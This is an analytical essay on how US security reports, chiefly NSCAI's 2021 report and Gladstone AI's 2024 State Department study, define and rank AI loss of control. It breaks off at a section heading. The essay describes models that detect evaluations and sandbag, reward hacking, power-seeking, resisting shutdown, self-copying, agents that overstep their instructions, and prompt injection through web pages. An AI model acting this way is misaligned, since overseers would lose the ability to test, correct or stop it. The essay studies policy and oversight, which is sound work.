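# How national security assessments of advanced AI have treated loss of control

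## What loss of control means and who writes national security assessments

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means a situation in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Since 2021, a congressional commission, a State Department contractor, several think tanks and the intelligence agencies have each had to decide what to tell the United States security establishment about it. Their usual methods fit the subject badly because a security assessment normally describes an adversary with aims and means, such as a hostile state, a terrorist group or a spy. Loss of control need not involve an adversary, and the AI system may come from an American company that nobody regards as an enemy. These bodies reached very different answers, partly because they used the term to mean different things and partly because their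 standing differed greatly.

### Loss of control, misalignment, misuse and malfunction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey by Yoshua Bengio and many co-authors, defines loss of control more strictly than the definition above, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still does. The new wording plainly covers a system that engineers could stop only by shutting down and replacing critical servers, whereas the old wording left it unclear whether such a case counted.

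RAND researchers invented an example scenario in 2025, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) retell. An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow almost to a stop, and the system resists removal when people take machines offline. People eventually recover, but slowly.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It is one possible cause of loss of control, but a misaligned system can still be under control. For example, a model that cheats to get a high score on a test, instead of doing the task its user set, is misaligned in a small way. The user can notice and start again.

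Misuse is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause. When a criminal gang has a model search a hospital's network for weaknesses, the model does what its user wants, and the harm comes from the user's intent. An ordinary malfunction can happen without a malicious user or a model pursuing an unintended goal. For example, a chatbot may invent a court precedent that a lawyer then cites in a brief. The error does harm, but anyone who checks the citation can correct it.

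The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that would turn such everyday trouble into loss of control: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. Experts who disagree about the risk mostly disagree about one of these conditions. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

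The categories sometimes overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that people may deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Such a release would be both misuse and loss of control. An attacker can also turn an AI agent against its user by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. Stix and colleagues add that a software defect could trigger loss of control in a system with enough access, even without a misaligned goal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* uses one phrase both for malevolent people who get hold of AI and for AI that evades its makers. The classification matters because an author who files an incident under misuse will look for a culprit and for ways to keep the technology from them, while one who files it under misalignment will look at the developer's training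 and tests.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make the more basic complaint that writers on the subject often never define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI disrupts something they depend on, such as the food supply. The AI can be far short of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks). The complaint is fair, but the definition is so broad that it includes losses that, as they accept, have existed for a long time, and it would give little help to an official who has to rank threats.

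### Two meanings in security writing

Security writers used the phrase "loss of control" before most of them had in mind AI systems that evade human control. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, used it in the subtitle of *Technology Roulette* (2018), which he wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Technology Roulette* is about armed forces losing control of their own technology, and AI is one of its cases, alongside synthetic biology and autonomous systems. Danzig drew on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems to conclude that complex, opaque, novel and interactive technologies will produce accidents, emergent effects (behaviour that nobody designed, arising when systems interact) and sabotage. He wrote that the American security establishment "will lose control of what it creates" on a number of occasions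 and in a number of ways.

Danzig accepted that the United States should seek military superiority, but argued that superiority does not bring security. Deterrence, the usual argument for superiority, reduces attacks but does not prevent accidents. Other countries also copy each innovation, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety, and the number of interacting systems grows. He therefore expected progress towards superiority to raise the risk of loss of control, though he thought nobody could reliably estimate by how much. He also expected keeping "humans in the loop", the standard reassurance, to help little, and less as time goes on.

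He therefore recommends that the military shift some of its effort from preparing for malicious acts to planning for unintended harm. He wants designers to build for recovery as well as performance, since control is very expensive to restore once an institution depends on a technology. He also recommends that the United States work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans and treaties, because a pathogen or computer virus that somebody else releases by accident may harm Americans too.

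Loss of control in this sense does not require a machine with aims of its own, and some later writers with similar concerns ruled one out. A *Foreign Affairs* essay that CNAS (2019) posted warned that a perceived race would push countries to deploy unsafe AI, but said there was "no need to fear a robot uprising". *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) also ties the loss of human control to military competition and shortcuts in testing. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, worried about the fragility of machine learning and what happens when it fails inside a power plant or a weapons platform.

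In the later meaning, the AI system itself evades its overseers. By 2024 the phrase had shifted to this meaning even at Danzig's own think tank, where CNAS (2024) listed loss of control beside alignment among the technical safety challenges that could lead to catastrophe. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists "loss of control to rogue superintelligence" separately from malicious use by rogue actors. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control more soberly, as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI.

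The two meanings call for different precautions. Danzig's remedies suit failures that occur whether or not anyone is testing for them, such as a leak from a faulty valve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. If this continues, a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than engineers would normally assume. A security official who takes "loss of control" to mean the kind of accidents Danzig describes will order more testing, which may not be enough.

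The Department of Defense has used "loss of control" in another sense. In its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, it told designers to guard against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning that an enemy takes over the weapon. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that directive. Stix and colleagues looked for a definition they could borrow, and found that the phrase can mean an aircraft departing from its flight path in aviation, or a radioactive source going missing in the nuclear industry. They decided that none of these definitions would transfer to AI.

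### Apollo Research's degrees of loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) is an attempt by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research to make the term "loss of control" usable. Apollo tests AI models for deception and for the ability to evade safety evaluations. Stix and colleagues started from existing definitions and found that even the two with the broadest backing disagree. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read broadly, that covers a coding agent that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. The 2025 wording of the international safety report excludes this incident because people regained control easily.

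So the team turned from definitions to scenarios. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They compared these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and from the comparison they drew up three degrees:

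- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here. So does a purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent, whose user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and containment is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, among them engineered pandemics, a large war and failures of critical infrastructure.
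- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects humanity as a whole. The remaining four scenarios all end in extinction.

Apollo uses the term "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict degrees. It sets the boundary between deviation and the bounded degree at $1.4 billion of economic damage. This is the $1 billion threshold for a cyberattack on data from the Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011, adjusted for inflation. In that assessment, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set the losses that make an incident a national-level event.

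The scheme's best idea is probably to tie its scale to a measure that American officials already had, but the particular number is open to challenge. The 2011 assessment set a threshold of only $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system blacked out a city at a cost of $500 million, the event would exceed that threshold, yet Apollo's scheme would class it as a deviation.

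The chart's two axes also amount to a single scale of economic damage, because the authors could not work out a separate cost for persistence and used the same dollar estimate for both. A program that nobody can remove but that does little harm would have no proper place on the chart. The authors list such cases as a subject for further research.

The grading is more useful for describing loss of control than for measuring it. Officials can use it to ask whether an author means a wiped database or human extinction. Apollo Research warns that conflating the two invites overreaction to small failures and poor preparation for grave ones. Others have since divided the cases differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a scale that rises to Level 5, at which corrective measures no longer work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers only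 catastrophic cases and separates those in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. In July 2026, Chin and colleagues still found the discussion "diverse and divided".

### Who writes the assessments, and with what authority

A congressional commission has the most formal mandate of any outside adviser. *Congressional Commissions* (2017), from the Congressional Research Service, describes one as a temporary advisory body that Congress establishes, that reports to Congress, and that has some or all of its members appointed by members of Congress. Policy commissions typically submit findings along with recommendations for legislative or executive action. Commissions vary considerably in structure and powers, but Congress is not obliged to follow their recommendations. A commission's influence depends on who served on it and whether legislators turn its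 proposals into bills.

In a contract study, a government department pays an outside firm or institute to answer a question. The main case is the 2024 report by the company Gladstone AI for the State Department. The contract shows that some office wanted the work done, but not that the office agrees with the result. Headlines can easily confuse a government-commissioned report with a government report. A disclaimer such as "does not reflect the views of the government" means that nobody can cite the findings as official judgement and no agency has to defend or act on them, though it doesn't mean the government rejects them. It also lets the authors write things that officials would never clear. Such a study is therefore useful for learning what a department was willing to hear, but a poor guide to what it believed.

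Think tanks such as RAND and CNAS publish under their own names, with money from agencies, foundations or private donors. Public funding means that a government office asked for the answer, while private funding means only that a donor thought the question important. Access to officials is a separate matter from funding. CNAS launched Danzig's report with a panel that included officials from the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence community. The panel is good evidence that such officials were listening, but it is no evidence that they adopted his recommendations.

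Anyone can write a private strategy paper, and nobody in government has to read it. Its influence depends on its authors' reputation and the strength of its argument. One example is the 2025 proposal that states should deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

In an intelligence assessment, the agencies give their own judgement, so it comes closest to showing what the government itself, rather than its advisers, considers a threat. But intelligence analysts by convention leave policy recommendations to others, and their work is mostly about foreign actors. If they write little about loss of control, it may be because they think it unlikely, or because they think an accident in a Californian laboratory is not their responsibility.

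### Questions for each document

Documents of such unequal standing are comparable only if one puts the same questions to all of them:

1. Who commissioned the work, and who paid for it?
2. How did the authors define loss of control, if they did?
3. What did they think would cause it: misalignment, accident, haste, an enemy, or some mixture?
4. Where did they rank it beside hostile states, terrorists and misuse?
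5. What evidence did they use? Experiments, interviews, invented scenarios and analogies with nuclear weapons do not carry the same weight.
6. What remedy did they propose?
7. What followed?

It is often hard to establish how a report ranks loss of control against other risks, since it may give the subject a chapter without making the comparison. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) considers control alongside capability and intent when it treats AI as a source of threat, which at least puts the subject in the terms that threat analysts use for adversaries. It is even harder to establish whether a report influenced policy. A law or an executive order that comes after a report may be unrelated to it, and an official who found the report persuasive may never say so in public. The best evidence is a specific proposal that reappears recognisably in a bill, a budget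 or an order, and the next best is an official who names the report as a reason for acting.

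## The 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, and asked it how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defence needs. NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report lists what the act told the commissioners to examine: national competitiveness, technological advantage, international cooperation, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics, data, and the future evolution of AI. The clause on military risk, which The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm* quotes, names the law of armed conflict and "escalation dynamics". Most of the other topics concern keeping the United States ahead, and NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* sums up the mission as maintaining the American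 advantage in AI.

Congress and the executive branch nominated fifteen commissioners, a mix of technologists, business executives, academics and national security professionals. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google and later a co-author of the *Superintelligence Strategy* paper, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, was vice chair. The commission issued interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020 and published a draft of the final report in January 2021. It submitted the final version on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Because all fifteen commissioners had to be able to sign the text, it may have favoured subjects on which they already agreed.

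The final report is 756 pages long, according to The Black Vault, a document archive. Its 16 chapters are divided into Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", and Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", followed by appendices, draft legislation and detailed plans for individual agencies. In the January version, NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), the commissioners described Part I as covering AI-related threats "from state and non-state actors" and the government's own responsible use of AI. If threats come from actors, an AI system that goes wrong by itself falls under responsible use instead. The commissioners discussed such failures mainly in Chapter 4, on autonomous weapons, and Chapter 7, on how far officials can trust AI. The contents page, NSCAI's *The Final Report*, lists no chapter on general AI.

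### General AI and human control

The commission treated general AI as one of several welcome research prospects. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the technical primer before Chapter 1, lists five frontiers for the next decade of research: human-AI teaming, new ways of learning, edge computing (running AI on small devices in the field), better reasoning, and a move "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". The entry on general AI begins with the observation that AI so far has narrow and deep abilities, fundamentally different from those of people. The primer then describes a future in which AI helps humanity, with instant translation of obscure languages and drone images for rescue workers.

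The primer gives little space to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks), but probably not because the commission's staff were unaware of it. Former staff members Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues wrote in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* (2024) that many on their team had followed AGI since the commission's early days.

The full text of Chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, uses the phrase "loss of control" once in 18 pages, including notes, in a passage on the spread of weapons. The commissioners wanted research into features that would keep unauthorised people from using or reprogramming an autonomous weapon. The United States might then share these features with Russia and China to prevent the "proliferation or loss of control" of certain weapons. Their precedent was the permissive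 action link, a lock that prevents anyone without authority from arming a nuclear weapon. The United States shared that technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. This use of "loss of control" is close to that in the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, where it meant an enemy taking over the weapon.

In an endnote, the commissioners added that they were unsure whether AI has any equivalent of the nuclear lock, because a device that reduced accidental escalation by an AI system might also make that system a much better weapon. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, but software that makes a weapon follow orders more closely also makes it more useful, so a government would hesitate to give it to a rival.

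The chapter covers human control in much more detail. The commission endorsed the Pentagon's policy that human judgement must play a part in decisions to take life in armed conflict, but it defined that part narrowly. Once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can carry out the later steps alone, and the person remains accountable for the result. How often the weapon needs new authorisation depends on where it operates. A weapon that spends a long time in a city may need it frequently, while one under water or in space may need it less often. The commissioners rejected a rule that a person approve every step because they feared that commanders would use unguided weapons instead and cause more damage.

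These rules establish who is accountable for an attack but do not ensure that anyone can still stop it, so an officer may be fully accountable for a weapon that nobody can call back. The commission came closest to addressing this problem when it recommended "points of required human guidance", at which the weapon must wait until a person has reviewed its status. It recommended these only where commanders find them feasible and necessary.

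### How AI failure became a matter of reliability

The official summary of Chapter 7, NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, opens by warning that if AI systems often fail, or behave unpredictably with serious consequences, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. The wide adoption that the commission wanted therefore depends on safety. The term "justified confidence" comes from an international engineering standard, under which people need good grounds before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. Officials should ask in each case how much confidence is enough.

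The commission's final report begins with how AI goes wrong. An image classifier produces false alarms and misses, both of which engineers can count. It may also be brittle, working well within a certain range of conditions but failing at the limits of that range, which are difficult to find in advance. For example, a program that recognises tanks in desert photographs may overlook them in snow.

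The commission's main remedy is what the Pentagon calls test, evaluation, verification and validation. It judged the methods used for older equipment insufficient for AI and called for an entirely new type of testing. This testing would continue throughout a system's life and use both physical and virtual test ranges, with standards and metrics from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Because tests will miss some faults, the commission also wanted engineers to build the surrounding system to limit the damage. Components would check the data they receive and pass on, monitors would detect anomalies, and the whole system would undergo aggressive stress tests.

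Operators also cause failures, because they trust machines too much in some settings and too little in others, and struggle to stay aware enough of a situation to step in when they must. The commission therefore wanted research on teams of people and AI, including how each should recognise when to pass control to the other. It also wanted agencies to monitor systems in service to find and fix critical flaws before they caused "inadvertent disasters".

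Much of this would help against loss of control whether a system is broken or pursuing the wrong goal, because an operator needs monitoring, containment and a practised handover in either case. The approach is weaker where a system's faults also affect its test results. A missile-defence program trained to shoot down as many missiles as possible, with no penalty for false alarms, may fire at airliners, and a competent test will reveal this. But if a system behaves well only because it has recognised the test, as some recent models can, repeating the test will increase the developer's confidence without justification.

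Chapters 4 and 7 are also in tension. In Chapter 4 the commission judged that existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that the United States fields "safe and reliable" autonomous weapons. It cited legal reviews, the required approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding, and the retesting that the 2012 directive requires after changes. In Chapter 7 it wrote that older testing methods do not give enough assurance and that agencies lack common metrics for trustworthiness. Both judgements can be true if Chapter 4 is about who must approve a weapon and Chapter 7 is about the evidence available to them. But the approval is then only as reliable as the tests behind it, which the commission itself thought inadequate.

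### Accidental escalation and nuclear weapons

The commissioners trusted American weapons more than Russian or Chinese ones. They noted that Russia had used poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles in Syria and that neither country had published an equivalent of the 2012 directive. They thought AI-enabled weapons could widen a conflict by accident because the systems may fail to perform as intended or interact on the battlefield in complicated, untested ways, and because machines or people may misread signals. Automation also speeds up the fighting, which leaves less time to calm it down.

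NSCAI made five recommendations in response. One, which The Cipher Brief considered among the commission's most dramatic, was that the United States should publicly declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and should press Russia and China to do the same. This would restate existing US policy, under which only the President can authorise nuclear use. Although nobody could verify such promises, the commissioners thought they would help, because a country that believes its rivals keep people in charge of launch decisions has less reason to automate its own. They cited public reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authority.

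Reserving the decision to launch nuclear weapons for humans is the firmest limit on AI in Chapter 4, and it does not depend on testing. Because it excludes AI from that decision altogether, it would protect launch authority against a misaligned system as well as a faulty one. It does not cover the information used to make the decision. In an endnote, the commissioners accepted AI in early warning and in combining data from several sensors, partly to eliminate false detections. A president might therefore make an entirely human decision based on a warning that an AI system got wrong.

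The other recommendations were talks with Russia and China about AI in a crisis, standards of practice with allies, research on verifying arms agreements, and research on keeping autonomous weapons from spreading. The commissioners hoped the talks would eventually produce an agreement on autonomous systems modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The United States, Russia and China might also build "automated escalation tripwires" into their systems, which would prevent a system from escalating in certain situations without human intervention.

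The commission opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons. It argued that states had not agreed on a definition of these weapons, and that foreign inspectors could check compliance only by reading the weapons' code. It also expected that Russia and China would not keep any promises they made. But it was open to narrower limits on particular technologies if verifying them became possible.

### What three AI-risk organisations had asked for

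The commission had heard about misalignment before it finished its work. On 30 September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence sent it their *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). The first is a think tank on the gravest threats to humanity, the second a non-profit concerned with safeguarding life, and the third a technical research centre at Berkeley. They quoted Danzig's *Technology Roulette* and made sixteen recommendations. Five of these have little direct bearing on AI that goes wrong:

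- posts at the National Security Council for coordinating AI policy;
- more research on AI for pandemics and climate change;
- support for non-governmental forums on AI;
- technical advice to countries that receive American aid;
- a review of AI directives at least twice a year.

The remaining eleven bear on safety more directly, and most have some counterpart in the final report.

| Request in September 2020 | Nearest passage in the final report |
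|---|---|
| Protocols for rapid de-escalation, and human oversight of AI that controls nuclear weapons | Chapter 4: human authority over nuclear use, crisis talks, tripwires |
| Talks on AI safety with rivals as well as allies | Chapter 4: talks with Russia and China, about military AI |
| A new executive order on autonomous weapons | Chapter 4: endorsement of existing Pentagon policy, with no new order |
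| Incentives that put safety before speed | Chapter 7: channels for staff to raise concerns, with audits and oversight |
| A well-defined use for each system before development | Chapter 7: possible labels stating the narrow task a system suits |
| Safety standards in defence procurement | Chapter 7: NIST standards, and senior officials for responsible AI who shape procurement |
| An expert body on AI ethics that briefs the government twice a year | Chapter 7: a standing body of experts that gives advice as needed |
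| More money for research on AI safety and ethics | Chapter 7: more federal research on security, robustness and interpretability |
| Safety and ethics training throughout the security agencies | Chapter 7: continuing AI training across each organisation |
| Testing that accounts for rare, catastrophic failures | Chapter 7: a new type of testing, stress tests, designs that limit damage |
| More attention to AI in government forecasts, and to AGI in particular | *Artificial Intelligence in Context*: general AI as a research frontier |

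The overlap in the table does not establish that the three organisations influenced the commission. The commission had itself proposed the expert body earlier in 2020, and the organisations only endorsed it and asked for more frequent briefings. They also agreed with the commission in asking for training.

Some rows match only loosely. The organisations wanted tests to cover low-probability, very high-impact failures, such as a major escalation or a mass casualty event. The commission's summary of Chapter 7 refers to stress tests and disasters in general terms. The difference affects how engineers test, because a thousand routine trials may show that a system usually works but reveal little about a failure that happens once in a million uses.

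The commission covered misalignment less fully. The three organisations gave several causes for failures in complex systems: internal malfunctions, unanticipated interactions with the environment or other systems, and "misalignment between AI objective functions and human goals". An objective function is the score that a system learns to maximise, so a misaligned system does exactly what its training rewarded, but the reward was a poor stand-in for what people wanted. The commission's list of causes in Chapter 4 also includes malfunction and untested interaction, but it has machines or people misreading signals in place of misalignment. A misaligned weapon would presumably fall under failure to perform as intended, but the chapter does not distinguish it from a broken one.

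Yet the warning was muted. The three organisations gave misalignment only that one phrase in a 15-page comment and made no recommendation specifically about it. They gave AGI one sentence, which mentions "tremendous risk and uncertainty" and cites a magazine essay by Henry Kissinger in a footnote. The organisations worked hard to sound like the commission, praising its earlier papers and quoting its reports back to it, and most of their requests were for things a defence department already knew how to do. This approach may have been shrewd, but it gave the commissioners little reason to treat misalignment as a separate problem.

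Arms control experts had more success with a shorter list of requests. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) describes a November 2020 meeting at which a group of them asked commission representatives for human control over all decisions involving nuclear weapons, automated tripwires against escalation, and talks with Russia and China. The report included all three in some form. The tripwires are the best evidence that the meeting influenced the report, because the proposal is specific and reappears under the same name. The experts' requests were close to established nuclear policy, so the commissioners could adopt them without first deciding what future AI would be like.

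### Criticism in 2021, and the case for the commission

Klare's article both describes and criticises the January draft. He credits the commission with real concern about escalation, but mainly criticises the draft's "distinct Cold War character", by which he means that it presents AI as decisive in future wars and China as about to overtake the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a law firm, similarly described the second half of the report as being about winning "the global competition and AI arms race". An article in Just Security objected that the commissioners had recognised how unpredictable autonomous weapons can be, and should have explored in more depth what this means for civilians and international law.

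Haste is one likely cause of loss of control, so the criticism of the race bears on it too. In Chapter 4 the commissioners warned that competition could push states to field untested systems and leave too little time for human oversight. The pressure they described comes mostly from abroad, but their own advice added to it. Their interim report called adopting AI for defence "an urgent national imperative", as Breaking Defense (2019) reported. In it the commissioners conceded a tension between speed and safety, but added that technical hurdles must not become "excuses for inaction". The three organisations replied that political and military incentives might favour expediency. By January 2021 the tone was more careful, and the draft borrows a basketball coach's motto, "be quick, but don't hurry". Even so, NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* concluded that the United States "must act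 now to field AI systems".

The best defence of what the commissioners wrote is the state of AI in early 2021. Their primer lists the weaknesses of machine learning at the time: it could amplify biases in its data, was hard to interpret, needed large amounts of labelled data, and solved narrow tasks without transferring the skill to related ones. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to have the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by 2025. Brittle image classifiers were an urgent problem for that plan, while general systems with their own aims were still speculative. The chapters on testing and escalation gave officials steps they could take immediately.

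The mandate is a weaker excuse. It was mostly about competitiveness, but Congress had also told the commissioners to consider "the evolution of artificial intelligence and appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology", as the three organisations reminded them. The act's definition of AI included systems "designed to think or act like a human". The commissioners also remarked in the primer that few people five years earlier would have predicted programs that write text almost indistinguishable from human prose. That rapid progress was a good reason to modestly expand the entry on general AI and ask what would happen to the testing plan if the surprises continued.

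Specialists discussed and cited the parts of the report on reliability and escalation. At a CNAS (2021) panel on military AI, held the week the report was published, Paul Scharre's first question was about how the report treated weapon risks. The National Academies (2023) later quoted the commission's call for a new type of testing in the summary of a study on testing AI.

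## The 2024 Gladstone AI report for the State Department

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote *Defense in Depth* for Gladstone AI, a State Department contractor with a staff of four that briefs American officials on AI. The report treats AI that goes wrong as a weapons proliferation problem, whereas the 2021 commission had treated it as unreliable equipment. It names two catastrophic risks from advanced AI: weaponization, its word for the gravest misuse, and loss of control. To deal with both, it proposes a licensing agency, limits on the size of new models and an international body to verify compliance. Misalignment is central to its case, though the commission gave the subject almost no space.

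### How the State Department came to commission it

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris ran an AI start-up before they began working on AI risk. They told VentureBeat that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, made it obvious to them that AI would keep improving as developers built larger models. They left their company, studied AI safety with researchers at the leading laboratories, and began briefing defence and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain.

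According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials at many of the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible. In late 2021 the brothers found an office that accepted responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Its teams work with other agencies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Jeremie Harris briefed the bureau with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was then Gladstone's chief executive. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

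Gladstone persuaded the bureau that the subject mattered before winning the contract to study it, so the contract is weak evidence that anyone in government had reached that view independently.

The bureau's mission also influenced the answer. An office that works against the spread of weapons can act on a technology that could kill on a large scale and whose access governments can limit. Its usual tools are export controls, agreements among supplier countries, and inspections. Gladstone described its task as assessing the "proliferation and security risk from weaponized and misaligned AI", in a passage reprinted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*. A department that regulates consumer products would presumably have wanted a report about testing and liability.

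Gladstone spent thirteen months on the work and spoke to more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud companies, AI safety organisations, and formal and informal contacts at the leading laboratories. Jeremie Harris said in an interview for GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that Gladstone had also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) looked for weaknesses in its analysis and recommendations. Gladstone submitted a survey of the technology in November 2023 and dated the action plan 26 February 2024. It released the plan on 11 March, with a statement on the first page that the views were the authors' own and did not reflect those of the State Department or the government.

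### The argument from AGI to catastrophe

The earlier document, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), gives the fullest version of the argument. It begins with AGI, defined as AI that exceeds people in all or nearly all economic and strategic domains. It notes that the computing power behind the leading models was growing about fourfold a year and that larger models were consistently more capable. Executives and researchers at the top laboratories thought AGI was plausible within five years.

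The Gladstone report then argues that nobody knows how to give such a system the right goal, because a capable system finds ways to score well in training without doing the job. Researchers call this the outer alignment problem. In one OpenAI experiment, a program rewarded for its score in a boat-racing game learned to circle inside an enclosed area, hitting objects to collect points, instead of running the race as intended. In another, human raters judged whether a simulated robot arm had grabbed a ball, and the program learned to place the hand between the ball and the rater's viewpoint so that it only appeared to grab the ball.

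Even if developers choose a good goal, the system may learn a different one, which is called the inner alignment problem. In a game called CoinRun, researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old location. Before that, nobody could have told from the program's behaviour whether it had learned to reach the coin or the location. The kind of testing the 2021 commission recommended would find such an error only if a test happened to include a situation where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

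The last step in the survey's argument is that a system with a wrong goal could cause disaster. A system can pursue almost any goal better if nobody switches it off, it has more resources and nobody changes the goal. The survey calls the resulting behaviour power-seeking and emphasises that it requires neither consciousness nor human ambition. It cites experiments in which simple agents in simulated environments learned to seek positions that left them the most options. Edouard Harris had worked on this question himself, and Gladstone had published POWERplay, a tool for measuring such tendencies. The survey concludes that a system which resists shutdown and correction and gathers resources without limit "will necessarily cause large-scale physical destruction as a side effect".

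The evidence gets weaker at each step. The boat and coin experiments were real and had clear results. The power-seeking experiments used simple agents in artificial worlds, and extending their results to future language models is largely theoretical. "Necessarily" is therefore too strong a word, particularly as the Gladstone report says elsewhere that the level of capability at which the danger begins is unknown. The report also found no technical consensus on how hard it would be to keep advanced AI under control.

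Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, had argued that a system would stop resisting shutdown once it achieved its goal. Harris and colleagues reply that developers train current models on measures that can always improve a little further, so the system never finishes. They also address the suggestion that someone could unplug a dangerous system, answering that a capable one with internet access might already have copied itself elsewhere. This assumes that the system can copy itself and that its operators wouldn't notice, and a security official would want to examine those assumptions separately.

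### Why weaponization and loss of control share a report

The report covers many other risks, including ordinary accidents and attacks on AI systems, but Gladstone concentrates on weaponization and alignment failure. It argues that both are already happening in mild forms. People have used AI to write malware and impersonate others, and models exploit the measures developers train them on. Controls against these two risks, such as licensing and reporting requirements, would also help with the rest. There is also a diplomatic reason for the focus. Fear of AI weapons encourages countries to race, but a misaligned system endangers its own developers too, so rival governments have a shared interest in caution.

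The action plan describes the dangers as "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling", which brings both risks within the bureau's mandate. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen enables an existing kind of WMD, and a model that can cripple a country's power grid on command is something like a new kind. Loss of control counts as WMD-like only because of the scale of the harm, since an AI system nobody can contain might kill as many people as a nuclear weapon. Harris and colleagues add that proliferation increases both risks. Each additional developer could launch an attack or make a fatal mistake, so a nonproliferation office can respond to both risks by limiting access to the most powerful models and chips.

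This reasoning applies best to open release. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it can never recall them. Anyone can then fine-tune the model, or train it a little further for a new purpose. The survey estimates that adding dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking, costs a few hundred dollars, and cites experiments in which people accidentally removed a model's safety training for less than a dollar of computing. It calls such a release "an irreversible proliferation event".

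The proliferation framing only partly fits loss of control. Nonproliferation policy tries to keep dangerous technology with the holders a government trusts. This helps against theft and misuse, but a misaligned system is also dangerous when a trusted holder has it, and according to the survey such risks persist under "a well-intentioned operator". Export controls would not prevent an American laboratory from building the first uncontrollable system. The plan therefore also needs limits on American companies, which a bureau concerned with foreign proliferation is poorly suited to impose.

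The action plan also defines loss of control narrowly, as an alignment failure in a system so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain it. This is close to Apollo Research's strict degree. *On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a long commentary by a blogger who shares many of the report's fears, objected that people might also give control away, because competition could push companies and governments to hand decisions to AI systems that work exactly as intended. The survey describes companies handing over their strategy and management in this way. It calls the timing and likelihood unclear but does not rule the risk out. The action plan's definition does not cover it.

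### What laboratory staff told the authors

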